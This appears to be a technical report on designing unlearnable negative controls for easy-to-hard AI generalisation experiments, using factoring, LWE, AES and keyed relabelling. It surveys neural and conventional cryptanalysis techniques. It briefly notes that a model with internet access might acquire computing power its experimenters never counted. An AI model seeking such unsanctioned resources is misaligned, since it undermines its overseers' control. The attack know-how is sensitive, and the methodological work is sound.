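Nobody can work out the answers to the hard items from the questions, so the experimenter starts with the answer, called a planted solution, and builds the question around it. For factoring, the experimenter chooses two primes and multiplies them. For noisy equations, the experimenter chooses the unknowns, computes the true values and adds the errors.

Planting can leave traces. *New RSA number factored* lists the two 130-digit primes behind RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that begins 2211. Suppose a question asked for the first digit of the smaller prime. There seem to be nine options, but the smaller prime can't exceed the square root of N, about 4.70 × 10¹²⁹, and it can't be below N/10¹³⁰, about 2.21 × 10¹²⁹, or the other prime would have more than 130 digits. The first digit must be 2, 3 or 4, and the learner can see this without factoring anything.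 (It is 4.)

Logic puzzles give a worse example. Suppose the experimenter secretly sets some variables to true or false, draws random constraints such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and keeps those that the secret setting satisfies. Three variables allow eight such constraints, and the secret setting violates only one of them. In the other seven, each variable appears with its correct value four times and with the wrong value three times. A learner can therefore guess that each variable has the value it appears with most often. For a variable that appears in 13 constraints, this guess is right about 70% of the time.

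A trapdoor is a secret that makes a public function easy to invert. In the RSA cryptosystem, anyone can cube a number modulo N, but undoing this is easy only for someone who knows the factors of N. With N = 33, cubing 4 gives 64, which is 31 modulo 33. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out that raising to the 7th power reverses the cubing, and 31⁷ is 4 modulo 33. With a trapdoor, the experimenter can also answer questions that somebody else chose. But if the trapdoor leaks, it exposes every answer, not just one as a leaked planted solution would.

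### Why difficulty usually has to come from size

Some problems are random self-reducible, which means that anyone can turn a given instance into a random one of the same size and convert the random instance's solution back. This makes it nearly impossible to sort instances of a fixed size into easy and hard, which would otherwise be a convenient way to make the easy items look just like the hard ones.

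The discrete logarithm problem, finding a from gᵃ modulo p, has this property. For example, with p = 11 and g = 2, a program that can solve only the instance 8, for which it returns the exponent 3, can also be used to find the exponent of 7. We multiply 7 by a random power of 2, say 2⁶, which is 9 modulo 11. The product is 63, or 8 modulo 11, so the program returns 3. The exponent of 7 is therefore 3 − 6 = −3, which is equivalent to 7 because the powers of 2 modulo 11 repeat every ten steps.

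If a program solves one instance in a thousand, it can usually solve any instance by trying about a thousand random shifts of it. So either easy instances are extremely rare or every instance is fairly easy. Rare easy instances exist, such as those with exponents below 1,000, but choosing them amounts to choosing a smaller problem.

Nobody knows of a similar shift for factoring, which has easy instances at every size. If two primes are close together, their product N is a perfect square minus a small perfect square. For example, 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. An experimenter could use close primes for the easy items and independent random primes for the hard ones, with the same number of digits in both. The method for close primes doesn't help with the hard items, but those still need primes large enough to resist general factoring methods.

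### Setting the compute threshold

The hard items have to be large enough that the best known attack on a single one costs more than the learner's whole budget. It is not enough that the learner can't afford to solve the entire test. On N two-option questions, a learner that solves s of them and guesses the rest has an expected accuracy of

1/2 + s/(2N)

Tools make s larger than one might expect. Stamm-Wilbrandt factored a 100-digit number in less than 8 minutes on a six-core desktop computer. A model with a day's access to such a machine could factor 180 of these numbers, which would raise its expected accuracy on a 1,000-question test to 59%.

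The choice of program matters too, since an older one took Stamm-Wilbrandt an hour and a half for the same number. In *cuda-mpqs*, Heinrichs and Januszewski present an open-source program that factors numbers of up to 512 bits on graphics processors. They used it on a 512-bit challenge number in July 2026.

For larger numbers, the best published method is the number field sieve, whose cost grows roughly as

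exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The formula gives ratios of computing time between sizes, so the experimenter needs one measured time to start from. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), factoring the 250-digit RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years. From that, the formula predicts 13 core-minutes for a 100-digit number. Stamm-Wilbrandt's run took up to 48 core-minutes, so the formula is off by less than a factor of four over a range in which computing time changes about a hundred-million-fold.

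Now suppose the learner's whole budget, from pretraining to tool use, is 10²⁷ operations. If a core performs two billion operations per second, RSA-250 took about 1.7 × 10²⁰. The formula then gives:

| Size of N | Estimated operations | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 3.5 × 10²² | about 30,000 times cheaper |
| 2,048 bits | 4 × 10³¹ | about 40,000 times more expensive |
| 3,072 bits | 1.5 × 10³⁸ | about 150 billion times more expensive |

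A 1,024-bit number would be a poor choice because the learner's budget would be enough to factor tens of thousands of numbers that size. It would still be larger than the public factoring record, which *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives as 896 bits as of 1 December 2026.

Including pretraining makes the threshold stricter than necessary for factoring, since most of the work can't start until N exists. For discrete logarithms, however, much of the work depends only on the prime p. A learner could do that work in advance for a well-known prime, so the experimenter should draw a new one.

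The budget is also reliable only to the extent that the learner's access to computing power is limited. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896. A model with internet access might likewise find machines that the experimenter never counted, and disconnecting it is easier than estimating how much computing power it could obtain.

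The experimenter needs a safety margin because these estimates are rough. *New RSA number factored* estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 10¹⁰ times as much work as factoring RSA-260, which has 862 bits. *Is RSA broken?* gives a ratio of 3.5 × 10¹⁰ for the 896-bit number, although the ratio should be smaller because 896 bits is closer to 2,048. *Is RSA broken?* also attributes the three factoring records of 2026 to faster engineering, not new mathematics. A margin of 40,000 would allow for a good deal of speedup from such engineering.

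No fixed margin protects against a new mathematical attack, and the best attack may not be public. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected systems but urged a faster move to post-quantum standards, whose mathematics doesn't share the weaknesses. Those standards replace systems that mostly depend on factoring and discrete logarithms, so a new control should probably avoid both.

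Noisy linear equations look safer, especially without added algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on some structured versions. The attack is far from practical, and Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream versions, structured or unstructured. Other results in the same collection strengthened the case for the unstructured versions.

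For AES, the hard items should use all ten rounds, with fewer rounds only for the easy items and the positive control. Hard items shouldn't use the smallest number of rounds that nobody has broken, because that number can change. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new way to attack AES with fewer rounds than the standard, though the attack doesn't affect systems in use.

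### Why a shared key usually fails

Parity looks like a good hard task because standard neural networks learn it badly. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, in practice, even the parity of all the input bits is no easier to learn with gradient methods than the parity of a smaller subset. An experimenter might therefore choose the parity of one secret subset of the bits, call inputs with few 1s easy and inputs with many 1s hard, and expect 50% accuracy on the hard inputs.

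Let the secret be 10110010, so that the label is the parity of bits 1, 3, 4 and 7. The eight easiest inputs contain a single 1:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| 10000000 | 1 |
| 01000000 | 0 |
| 00100000 | 1 |
| 00010000 | 1 |
| 00001000 | 0 |
| 00000100 | 0 |
| 00000010 | 1 |
| 00000001 | 0 |

The labels, read from top to bottom, are the secret. For a hard input such as 11011111, the learner looks at bits 1, 3, 4 and 7, finds three 1s and answers 1. It will get all 256 possible inputs right this way. Eight random inputs would determine the secret only 29% of the time, so the "easy" training set is more informative than a random one of the same size.

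The same mistake is easy to make with ciphers. If the one-round and ten-round items share an AES key, a learner can recover the key from a few one-round encryptions and then use it to compute the ten-round answers.

Ordinary networks don't solve equations, but sparse inputs help them too. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, explain this with correlations. Write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, so that the parity of k secret bits is their product, and let μ be the average value of an input bit. The covariance between a bit and the label is

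μᵏ⁻¹ − μᵏ⁺¹ for a secret bit, and 0 for any other bit

With uniformly random inputs, μ is 0, so for two or more secret bits every bit's covariance with the label is 0. If instead only one bit in 40 is a 1, μ is 0.95, and with 20 secret bits, each has a covariance of 0.037 with the label. The sampling error with 10,000 examples is between 0.003 and 0.004, small enough to identify all 20.

Cornacchia and Mossel prove that a two-layer network can learn the parity of k bits, for any even k, if it trains first on sparse inputs and then on uniform ones. In one version of the theorem, the computation required grows roughly as d³k⁸ for inputs of d bits. On uniform inputs alone, gradient methods of limited precision need a number of steps exponential in k. The proofs use special initial weights and training schedules, but the experiments used more standard ones. With 20 secret bits out of 100, a network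 learned the parity in 16,000 epochs, and without the sparse phase it had learned nothing after 25,000.

During the sparse phase, the network's error on uniform inputs stayed at one half, then fell quickly to zero once training on uniform inputs began. An experimenter who stopped after this easy phase would have seen what looked like a perfect negative control, although the training had already identified the secret bits. The network scored at chance only because it had been trained on almost no inputs with many 1s. Another learner could have used the same labels to solve the hard items.

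Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, show that training on sparse inputs first can speed up learning even when they are a small share of the data. A network that starts with the sparse inputs learns a parity of a fixed number of bits in a number of steps roughly proportional to d, the number of input bits. If sparse inputs make up less than about 1/d⁴ of the data, a network of similar size trained on all the data in random order, with some noise in its gradients, needs at least about d² steps. In their experiments with 100-bit inputs, training order affected the number of examples needed most when 1% of the inputs were sparse. When half were sparse, training on them first slowed learning.

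Later work removed the need for any particular order and allowed wrong labels. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, trained a two-layer network on the parity of 25 bits out of 50, with up to 5% of the labels flipped. Half of the training inputs were sparse and half were uniform. After a million steps, the network could label uniform inputs, while networks trained only on sparse or only on uniform inputs could not. They also prove that an efficient algorithm can learn noisy parities from such a mixture. Adding noise therefore doesn't make it safe for easy and hard instances to share a parity key if the experimenter chooses the inputs or selects them by difficulty rating.

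Worked solutions to the easy items can also reveal a shared key if they show which bits matter. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a very small transformer learned the parity of 10 secret bits out of 20 while training gradually let more of the input bits vary. Its accuracy stayed nearly perfect through all 20 phases with intermediate reasoning steps, but declined steadily without them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a simplified transformer can learn a parity from step-by-step solutions and then compute it directly as training removes the steps.

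The choice of inputs can also reveal the secret function. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) describes a distribution of training inputs, devised by Daniely and Malach, that shows which bits are relevant. In one version, the relevant bits all have the same value in about half of the examples, while the other bits are random, so a learner could find the relevant bits without looking at any labels. Medvedev and colleagues prove that if the training inputs may depend on the secret function, a specially built network can learn any function that a reasonably small circuit computes, because the choice of inputs can encode the function. An experimenter must therefore choose the easy items before drawing the key, and must not filter them afterwards by their labels.

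Easy and hard instances can safely share a key if the labels come from a pseudorandom function that is secure against chosen-input attacks, the experimenter selects the items without using the key, and the items come without worked solutions. Relabelling real questions with a keyed function relies on this exception.

For parities, the solution is to use separate secrets for easy and hard inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel study Hamming mixtures, functions in which inputs with few +1s follow the parity of one set of bits and all others follow the parity of a different set. They prove that for any fixed number of training phases, there is a mixture that noisy gradient descent on ordinary networks of reasonable size fails to learn, even though the last phase uses uniform inputs. They conjecture that a gradual change from one kind of input to the other would succeed, since training would then include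 enough examples of both rules. A control avoids this by excluding all hard labels from the easy-trained arm.

### Constructions and failure modes

The scores are expected accuracies on hard items with two answer options. An untrained model should score 50% in every row.

| Construction | After easy training | After hard training | Main ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rule for easy items, PRF with its own key for hard items | 50% | 50% | The key is older than the model, or the hard labels are unbalanced |
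| Readable rule for easy items, parity with its own secret for hard items | 50% | Up to 100% | Hard labels get into the easy training set |
| Factoring with growing numbers | 50% | 50% | The budget omits tools, a better attack exists, or N gives away the label |
| Noisy linear equations with more unknowns | 50% | 50% | There is too little noise, or added structure allows a better attack |
| Block cipher with more rounds | 50% | 50% | A new attack reaches the chosen number of rounds, or questions share a key |
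| Same secret parity for easy and hard items | Up to 100% | Up to 100% | Sparse inputs reveal the secret, so this is not a control |
| Same PRF key for easy and hard items | 50% | 50% | Items repeat, the function is only weakly pseudorandom, or the selection or worked solutions depend on the key |

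## Random-looking tasks that neural networks learned

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, have learned to predict small versions of the random-number generators built into programming languages. An experimenter might use such a generator to produce arbitrary-looking labels, since its output can pass demanding statistical tests. Networks have also made progress on weakened ciphers and noisy linear equations. None of these tasks is a safe negative control at the sizes where networks succeeded. The results also show how learning declines as a task grows, which helps experimenters choose both positive and negative controls.

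### Statistical tests and security

Programmers check random-number generators with test batteries such as BigCrush, which compute a fixed list of statistics on a long run of output and compare them with the values expected from true randomness. Each test is a distinguisher, but a cryptographic function has to withstand every distinguisher within the budget, including one written by someone who knows exactly how the function works.

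A linear congruential generator (LCG) can pass the battery and still be easy to predict. It computes each number from the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m

With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a first value of 1, the sequence is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, and then it repeats. Someone who knows m can work out the rest from the first three numbers. Subtracting consecutive values removes c, so modulo 16, 11 − 8 = a(8 − 1), or 7a = 3. The only solution is a = 5, which gives c = 8 − 5 = 3.

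The same two steps work on much longer numbers, provided the generator outputs them in full. Yet Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) point out in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* that an LCG with an 88-bit internal state can pass BigCrush.

### How a transformer predicts an LCG

Tao and colleagues tested whether transformers could learn to predict LCGs from examples alone. They trained models to continue sequences, each with its own a, c and first value, and tested them on values of a and c absent from training. When every sequence used the modulus 2,048, a model with one layer and one attention head (the part of a transformer that selects which earlier positions to use) could learn the task. A two-layer model reached 100% accuracy with a modulus of 2³², about 4.3 billion. The number of earlier values it needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus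 16 times larger required about twice as many.

The researchers also worked out the algorithm inside the one-layer model. It relies on a weakness visible in the short sequence above, where odd and even numbers alternate. In binary, the last digit repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four steps, and the last three every eight. The number eight steps back therefore gives the last three of the four digits.

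The model received each number as a separate symbol, without its digits, but learned to group numbers internally by their remainders after division by 2, 4 and higher powers of 2. To predict the next number, the attention head attends to the number 2ᵏ steps back, where 2ᵏ is the largest power of two that fits into the sequence so far, and copies its k lowest binary digits. It uses other earlier positions to work out the higher digits. Accuracy therefore jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. When the researchers blocked every position except the one with the most attention, the model could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones.

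Sequences whose modulus never occurred in training were harder. Models needed at least three layers, and the largest modulus they could handle was 2¹⁶. They first had to estimate the modulus, and one attention head did this by attending to the largest numbers so far. The researchers confirmed the head's role by running the model on a sequence with modulus 2,048 and replacing the head's output with its output from a sequence with modulus 1,024. The model then often predicted numbers below 1,024.

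The transformers learned a real method, but it needs longer sequences as the modulus grows, whereas the algebraic method needs only three numbers for any modulus. A transformer's failure on an LCG with a larger modulus therefore doesn't show that the labels are unpredictable.

### Permuted generators and the need for easier training

Permuted congruential generators (PCGs) run an LCG internally but scramble each number before output. One version with a 16-bit state XORs the two halves of the state, writing 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they match, then rotates the result right by the number in the state's top three bits. For the state 10110010 01101001, the XOR gives 11011011. The state's top three bits, 101, stand for 5, so the last five bits of the result move to the front and the output is 11011110. This scrambling hides the short cycles of the LCG's low digits. PCGs pass BigCrush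 with a state of only 49 bits, and Python's numerical library NumPy uses a 128-bit version by default.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained models of up to about 50 million parameters on PCGs with moduli from 2¹⁴ to 2²². They again tested on unseen values of a and c. For the type they studied most closely, the models needed about ½√m earlier outputs to exceed 90% accuracy, which is 128 outputs for a modulus of 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for 2²². A single model trained on several types of generator together also exceeded 90% accuracy on all of them after 512 outputs.

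If the square-root trend continued, predicting NumPy's generator would require 2⁶³ outputs, or about nine billion billion. But Tao and Barkeshli cite a conventional attack from 2020 that recovers the internal state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 CPU hours, if the attacker knows the multiplier and the modulus. At two billion operations per second, this is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly one seven-billionth of the 10²⁷ budget used above for factoring.

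The attack uses complete 64-bit outputs, and a label that keeps only one or two bits reveals less. Hiding bits does not guarantee unpredictability, though, since a transformer predicted the 256th output of a 16-bit LCG with 95% accuracy when the LCG output only its top bit. Researchers may well use NumPy out of habit, so it is worth checking that the labelling script calls a cryptographic function instead.

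Training on a smaller modulus helped models learn a larger one, which is the most relevant finding for easy-to-hard experiments. A model that started from random weights and trained only on sequences with modulus 2²⁰ got stuck, and after 75,000 steps its accuracy at the 640th output was 4%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,024 possible outputs. A model that had first learned the modulus 2¹⁸ skipped the long stall and ended with much higher accuracy. Mixing in a small share of sequences with a smaller modulus also improved accuracy on the larger one, even when the model didn't learn the smaller one. When the target modulus was 2¹⁸, the best mixture began with 1% of sequences at 2¹⁶ and reduced that share to zero during training.

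Tao and Barkeshli found a likely reason in the models' internal representations, which grouped outputs by the number and length of their runs of zeros. Rotation changes neither. The same grouping appeared at different moduli, so a model could reuse it.

This is easy-to-hard transfer, but it differs slightly from the kind Hase and colleagues measured because the models also trained on the hard sequences. It casts doubt on the SGR's assumption that training on hard data gives a ceiling. The models nearly failed when trained on hard data alone but succeeded when trained on easy data and then hard data. An experimenter who saw only the 4% result might have mistaken a learnable task for a suitable negative control.

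### Ciphers with fewer rounds

A direct way to test a cipher as a source of labels is to train a network to imitate it. Xiao, Hao and Yao (2019) did this with DES, a 16-round cipher, in *Neural Cryptanalysis*. They trained networks on 65,536 inputs and their encryptions under one key, then measured how many bits of new encryptions the networks predicted correctly.

One round of DES changes only half of the bits and moves the rest, so a network that learns where the moved bits go and guesses the others scores 75%. Two of the three networks did this. The third, with a single wide layer, scored 99.7%. It also beat chance on two rounds but stayed at 50% on three. Xiao and colleagues couldn't reproduce an earlier researcher's claims to have predicted full DES and triple DES with a small network.

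They suspected that they failed at three rounds because their networks, which could be trained on a laptop, were too simple. The amount of training data can matter just as much. On Hitag2, a cipher used in car keys, accuracy rose from 66% to 98% when they increased the number of examples from 65,536 to about a million.

Networks got further when researchers gave them a narrower job. Gohr (2019), in *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, studied Speck32/64, a small cipher with 22 rounds, a 32-bit block and a 64-bit key. Gohr's networks saw two encryptions and had to decide whether the original inputs differed in one particular bit or were unrelated. Gohr compared them with a conventional method that uses the exact probability of every difference between two encryptions:

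| Rounds of Speck | Neural network | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 61.6% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 51.2% |

A neural distinguisher is a network trained to tell a cipher's output from random data, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. It can also help to find the key. The attacker guesses the key of the last round, uses it to undo that round, and gives the result to the network. A correct guess generally leaves stronger traces for the network to detect than a wrong one. Gohr used conventional analysis to add two rounds at the start of this attack and recovered keys for 11 rounds in about 15 minutes on one thread of a desktop processor, roughly 200 times faster than the previous best attack. An attacker with the key can compute every label, so a cipher can fail as a control several rounds beyond the last round at which a network can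 detect anything unusual in its output.

Direct training failed at eight rounds, so Gohr used a curriculum that started with an easier task. Later researchers simplified this into staged training. *SoK*, a review of the field by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, describes this as taking the best network for one number of rounds and continuing its training with one more round. One group froze the early layers after the easier stage and retrained only the final ones, on the theory that the features would carry over. As with PCGs, training on the easier version helped networks learn a harder one that they had failed to learn directly.

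Progress since 2019 has been slow, measured in rounds. *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the distinguisher for Speck32/64 from eight rounds to nine by transforming the data before training. Gerault and colleagues report that key recovery using neural distinguishers has reached 14 rounds. Accuracy also falls as rounds are added in other ciphers. For PRESENT, *Improved Related-Key Differential Neural Distinguishers for SPN Block Ciphers* (Ge and Wang, 2026) reports accuracies of 95.6% at seven rounds, 72.0% at eight and 53.7% at nine. Its networks receive four pairs of encryptions at once, made under keys with a known relationship, which is more information than Gohr's networks had.

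The last rounds in such a series are easy to misjudge. On a test with 1,000 questions, Gohr's 51.4% would be within one standard deviation of chance. A typical language-model benchmark is too small to detect such an effect, but a test with millions of examples can.

Some papers have made the opposite error by claiming success without enough evidence. Gerault and colleagues found one that claimed over 90% accuracy on all 28 rounds of the cipher GIFT-64 and 100% on the full cipher PRIDE. They reject both claims because the paper lacks the extraordinary evidence such results would require. Another paper claimed a seven-round distinguisher for a variant of GIFT because the network scored 64.87% on its training data, although it scored 50.02% on new data. Gerault and colleagues in effect used the full ciphers as negative controls. A simple network is very unlikely to have broken a respected cipher,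 so a high score points to a mistake in the experiment.

This reasoning works only if the cipher is strong enough for the learner being tested. Speck32/64 isn't, even with all 22 rounds. Its 64-bit key has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and if trying each one takes a thousand operations, a learner with a budget of 10²⁷ operations could search through all of them about 50,000 times.

### Noisy linear equations with sparse secrets

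Learning with errors (LWE) is the cryptographic problem of solving noisy linear equations modulo q for a secret they all share. Each equation, or sample, consists of a row of random numbers and a noisy result b. *SALSA* (Wenger, 2022), the first in a series of attacks, trained a transformer to predict b from the random numbers.

The transformer doesn't have to predict b well for this to work. Suppose q is 100 and the secret is (1, 0, 1). For the numbers (20, 35, 10), b is about 20 + 10 = 30. Adding 50, which is half of q, to the first number changes b to about 80, because the first entry of the secret is 1. Adding 50 to the second number doesn't change b, because that entry is 0. An attacker can recover the secret one entry at a time by making such changes to many inputs and averaging the effect on the transformer's predictions. With the secret, the attacker can compute every b to within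 the error. A model that scores only slightly above chance on an LWE control may therefore contain enough information to answer almost perfectly.

The attack depends on weakened secrets. Their entries have to be small, usually binary (0 or 1) or ternary (−1, 0 or 1), and in most settings the great majority have to be 0. The original version handled up to 128 unknowns, of which three were 1. Only 341,376 secrets of that size exist, so a computer could try them all. The original version also needed millions of samples with the same secret.

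Later versions start from at most a few thousand samples and combine them into millions of new ones through lattice reduction, a standard technique for making the random numbers smaller. Smaller numbers help because transformers struggle when the sum wraps around q many times. But reduction also increases the error and leaves some of the numbers as large as before. Researchers call the entries of the secret that multiply these large numbers "cruel" and the others "cool". Until recently, the attacks failed if more than three cruel entries were nonzero.

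*Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena et al., 2026) raised this limit to eight by training repeatedly on up to 400 million samples. With 512 unknowns and a 41-bit modulus, its attack recovered binary secrets with 75 nonzero entries, compared with 63 for earlier transformer attacks. There are about 10⁹¹ such secrets, too many to try one by one. With a 28-bit modulus, lattice reduction works less well, and the attack recovered secrets with at most 12 nonzero entries.

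They also ran a small experiment without lattice reduction, using 64 unknowns. One million samples, each used once, were enough for secrets with three nonzero entries. With six nonzero entries and noisy equations, the network needed 50 million samples, each used 20 times. Only about 75 million binary secrets of length 64 have six nonzero entries, so trying them all would have been easier than training the network.

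Researchers dispute whether transformers offer any advantage over conventional attacks. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024) ranked the transformer attack above the primal attack, a standard method that looks for an unusually short vector in a lattice. It ranked both below Cool and Cruel, a related method that tries all values of the cruel entries and then works out the cool ones statistically.

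Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2026), in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE*, argue that the benchmark ran the primal attack with poorly chosen settings. On one of the benchmark's problems, their version of the attack succeeded in five of six attempts, each within six hours on one server with a single modern graphics processor. Cool and Cruel had succeeded in two of ten attempts and needed at least 28 hours with 256 older graphics processors. They also show that Cool and Cruel is a form of a known attack and that the transformer appears to carry out a similar one implicitly.

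This is good evidence against the original ranking, but it doesn't settle where the newest transformer attack ranks. Alfarano and colleagues compare their results only with earlier transformer attacks and with Cool and Cruel, and their largest secrets have many more nonzero entries than those in the disputed benchmark.

None of these attacks threatens the standard uses of LWE. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) calls the settings where transformers compete with conventional methods weakened, because the secrets are sparse. CRYSTALS-Kyber, a standardised encryption system, draws each entry of the secret from the range −3 to 3 and doesn't force most of them to be 0. An experimenter doesn't need the efficiency of small secrets and can draw every entry uniformly from 0 to q − 1. The number of unknowns still has to be large, and q mustn't be too large relative to the error.

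### From learnable to unlearnable

The experiments give several series in which a task gets harder in small steps. The last column shows what conventional attacks can do:

| Task | Clear success by networks | Weak result or failure | Conventional attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCG with a known modulus | 100% at 2³² | None up to 2³² | Need three full outputs at any size |
| PCG | Over 90% at 2²² | 4% at 2²⁰ without easier training | Recover NumPy's 128-bit state from 64 outputs |
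| Imitating DES | 99.7% at one round | 50% at three rounds | Break all 16 rounds |
| Distinguishing Speck32/64 | 92.9% at five rounds | 51.4% at eight rounds | Find the key for 14 rounds in about 2⁶³ encryptions |
| LWE with 512 unknowns and a 28-bit modulus | Binary secrets with up to 12 nonzero entries | No success reported beyond 12 | Cool and Cruel also reaches 12 |

In the first four rows, conventional attacks solve much harder versions of the tasks than the networks did. A language model that can run code could use those attacks, and reasoning models have begun to find new ones. The hardest task in the series should therefore be chosen by how much computation the best known attack needs, as it was for factoring. The problem size at which networks stopped succeeding is a poor guide, because it has changed whenever researchers added data, changed the training order or rearranged the inputs.

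AES would suit such a series. The experimenter could use one round as a positive control and ten rounds as the negative control, with a few versions in between to show how weak an effect the experiment can detect. Nobody appears to have run an easy-to-hard experiment this way. The scores at intermediate rounds are hard to predict, so the experimenter would have to measure them in a pilot study with other keys.

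A series also makes an unexpected score easier to interpret. If a model learns something about the cipher, its accuracy should fall towards chance as the number of rounds grows, as it did for Speck and PRESENT. If a script gives away the correct option, accuracy will be about as high at ten rounds as at three.

The negative control should also be much harder than the hardest version in the training data. Networks that had learned seven rounds of Speck could then learn eight, and those that had learned a PCG with modulus 2¹⁸ could then learn one with modulus 2²⁰. A control only one step harder than the training problems would fall within the range where these studies found transfer.

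## Matching the control to the experiment it checks

A ten-round AES task can be impossible to learn and still be a poor control for an experiment on science questions. If some science questions appear in both the training and test sets, the repeats inflate the real score. A separate task made of random bits has no such repeats, so the model will still score at chance on it.

Epidemiologists require that the treatment not affect a negative control outcome, and that this outcome share the real outcome's sources of bias. *Negative controls and how to use them* takes these two conditions from a 2010 paper by Lipsitch and colleagues. In an easy-to-hard experiment, the treatment is training on easy problems and the outcome is accuracy on hard ones. Pseudorandom labels meet the first condition for any learner within the compute budget. Whether the control meets the second depends on how much of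 the real experiment it copies.

Researchers can't directly test whether two outcomes share their biases, so they have to argue that the biases are shared, and most don't. The guidance paper cites a review of 184 studies with negative controls. Only 4.3% of the studies gave a reason for expecting the same bias, and 43.5% didn't state what type of bias they were looking for. Machine-learning researchers have an easier job because they can run their own experiment's code on different labels, whereas epidemiologists have to find a suitable outcome in existing medical records.

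Other epidemiologists, following Schuemie and colleagues, use dozens of controls and treat the spread of the results as an estimate of the study's typical error. They don't require each control to share the bias. An easy-to-hard experiment would need dozens of different tasks to do this, because repeating one keyed task with dozens of keys reuses the same questions and code.

### What the control has to copy

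The table compares two controls. In the bit-string task, the label is the last bit of a string's AES encryption. In keyed relabelling, a pseudorandom function determines which option is labelled correct for each real question.

| Feature | Example of a bias | Do bit strings share it? | Does keyed relabelling share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Questions repeat, or the correct option tends to be the longest | No | Repeats yes, clues in the options no |
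| Answer format | One answer is correct more often than the others | No | Yes, if the new labels have the same frequencies |
| Length | The software cuts off long prompts or replies | No | Yes, if replies are as long as in the real experiment |
| Data split | Two versions of a question fall on opposite sides | No | Yes, if both versions get the same label |
| Label source | One annotator makes the same mistakes on easy and hard questions | No | No |
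| Prompts | The script marks the correct option | Only with the same script | Yes |
| Tuning | The experimenter reports the best of many runs | Only with the same search | Only with the same search |
| Grader | The software accepts vague or wrong replies | Only with the same software | Yes |

Keyed relabelling removes two of these biases, so it can't detect them. If the correct option tends to be the longest, or an annotator has consistent habits, the key breaks the pattern. The model then scores at chance on the control, while the pattern still raises its score on the real task. Such biases need separate checks. For clues in the options, the experimenter could show the model the options without the question.

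The effect of tuning on scores is easy to overlook. If a model guesses on a test of 1,200 four-option questions, the best of 20 independent runs will score about 27.3% on average, compared with 25% for a single run. An experimenter who picks the best of 20 runs in the real experiment therefore has to do the same in the control. Otherwise, the control's score won't include the gain that comes from picking the best run.

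The contamination audit *CleanScore* first limited replies to 320 tokens (words or pieces of words), which cut off 29.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to math word problems. After the audit raised the limit to 768 tokens and changed the grader to accept a second answer format, the model's accuracy on the published questions rose from 71% to 93%. A control with one-word answers would never have reached the 320-token limit.

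The audit also compared models' scores on 40 newly written science questions with their scores on rewordings of those questions. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 8.8 points lower on the original wording than on the rewordings when graded by the probability it gave to the text of each option, but 8.8 points higher when graded by the letter it wrote. With 40 questions, much of the difference between graders could be noise, but it is a good reason to use the same grader in the control as in the experiment.

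### Relabelling one question

Take a question that asks which gas plants use to make sugar. The options are (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen and (D) hydrogen, and the original answer is B. Relabelling it takes five steps:

1. Number the questions, giving exact copies and known rewordings the same number. Suppose this one is number 417.
2. Put the options in alphabetical order and number them from 0: carbon dioxide is 0, hydrogen 1, nitrogen 2 and oxygen 3. The label then belongs to an option's text, so it stays the same if the script shuffles the options.
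3. Encrypt 417 with AES under a fresh key and keep the last two bits. Suppose they are 10, which is 2 in binary.
4. Replace "carbon dioxide" with "nitrogen" as the correct answer in the data file.
5. Run the experiment's code on the new file without changing anything else.

The model trains on easy questions relabelled in this way and then answers hard questions relabelled with the same key. Its expected accuracy is 25% before training, after training on easy questions and after training on hard questions.

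Two bits make the four options equally likely. If some real answers are more common than others, the experimenter can copy their frequencies. On StrategyQA, for example, the more common answer has a 53.9% share. To match this, the experimenter could keep 16 bits, which give a number from 0 to 65,535, and assign that answer whenever the number is below 35,324. Always giving that answer then scores about 53.9% on the control as well, which becomes the baseline.

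About a quarter of the four-option questions will keep their original answer by chance. Redrawing these so that every answer changes would let a model that knows the science rule out the original answer and guess among the other three, scoring 33% instead of 25%.

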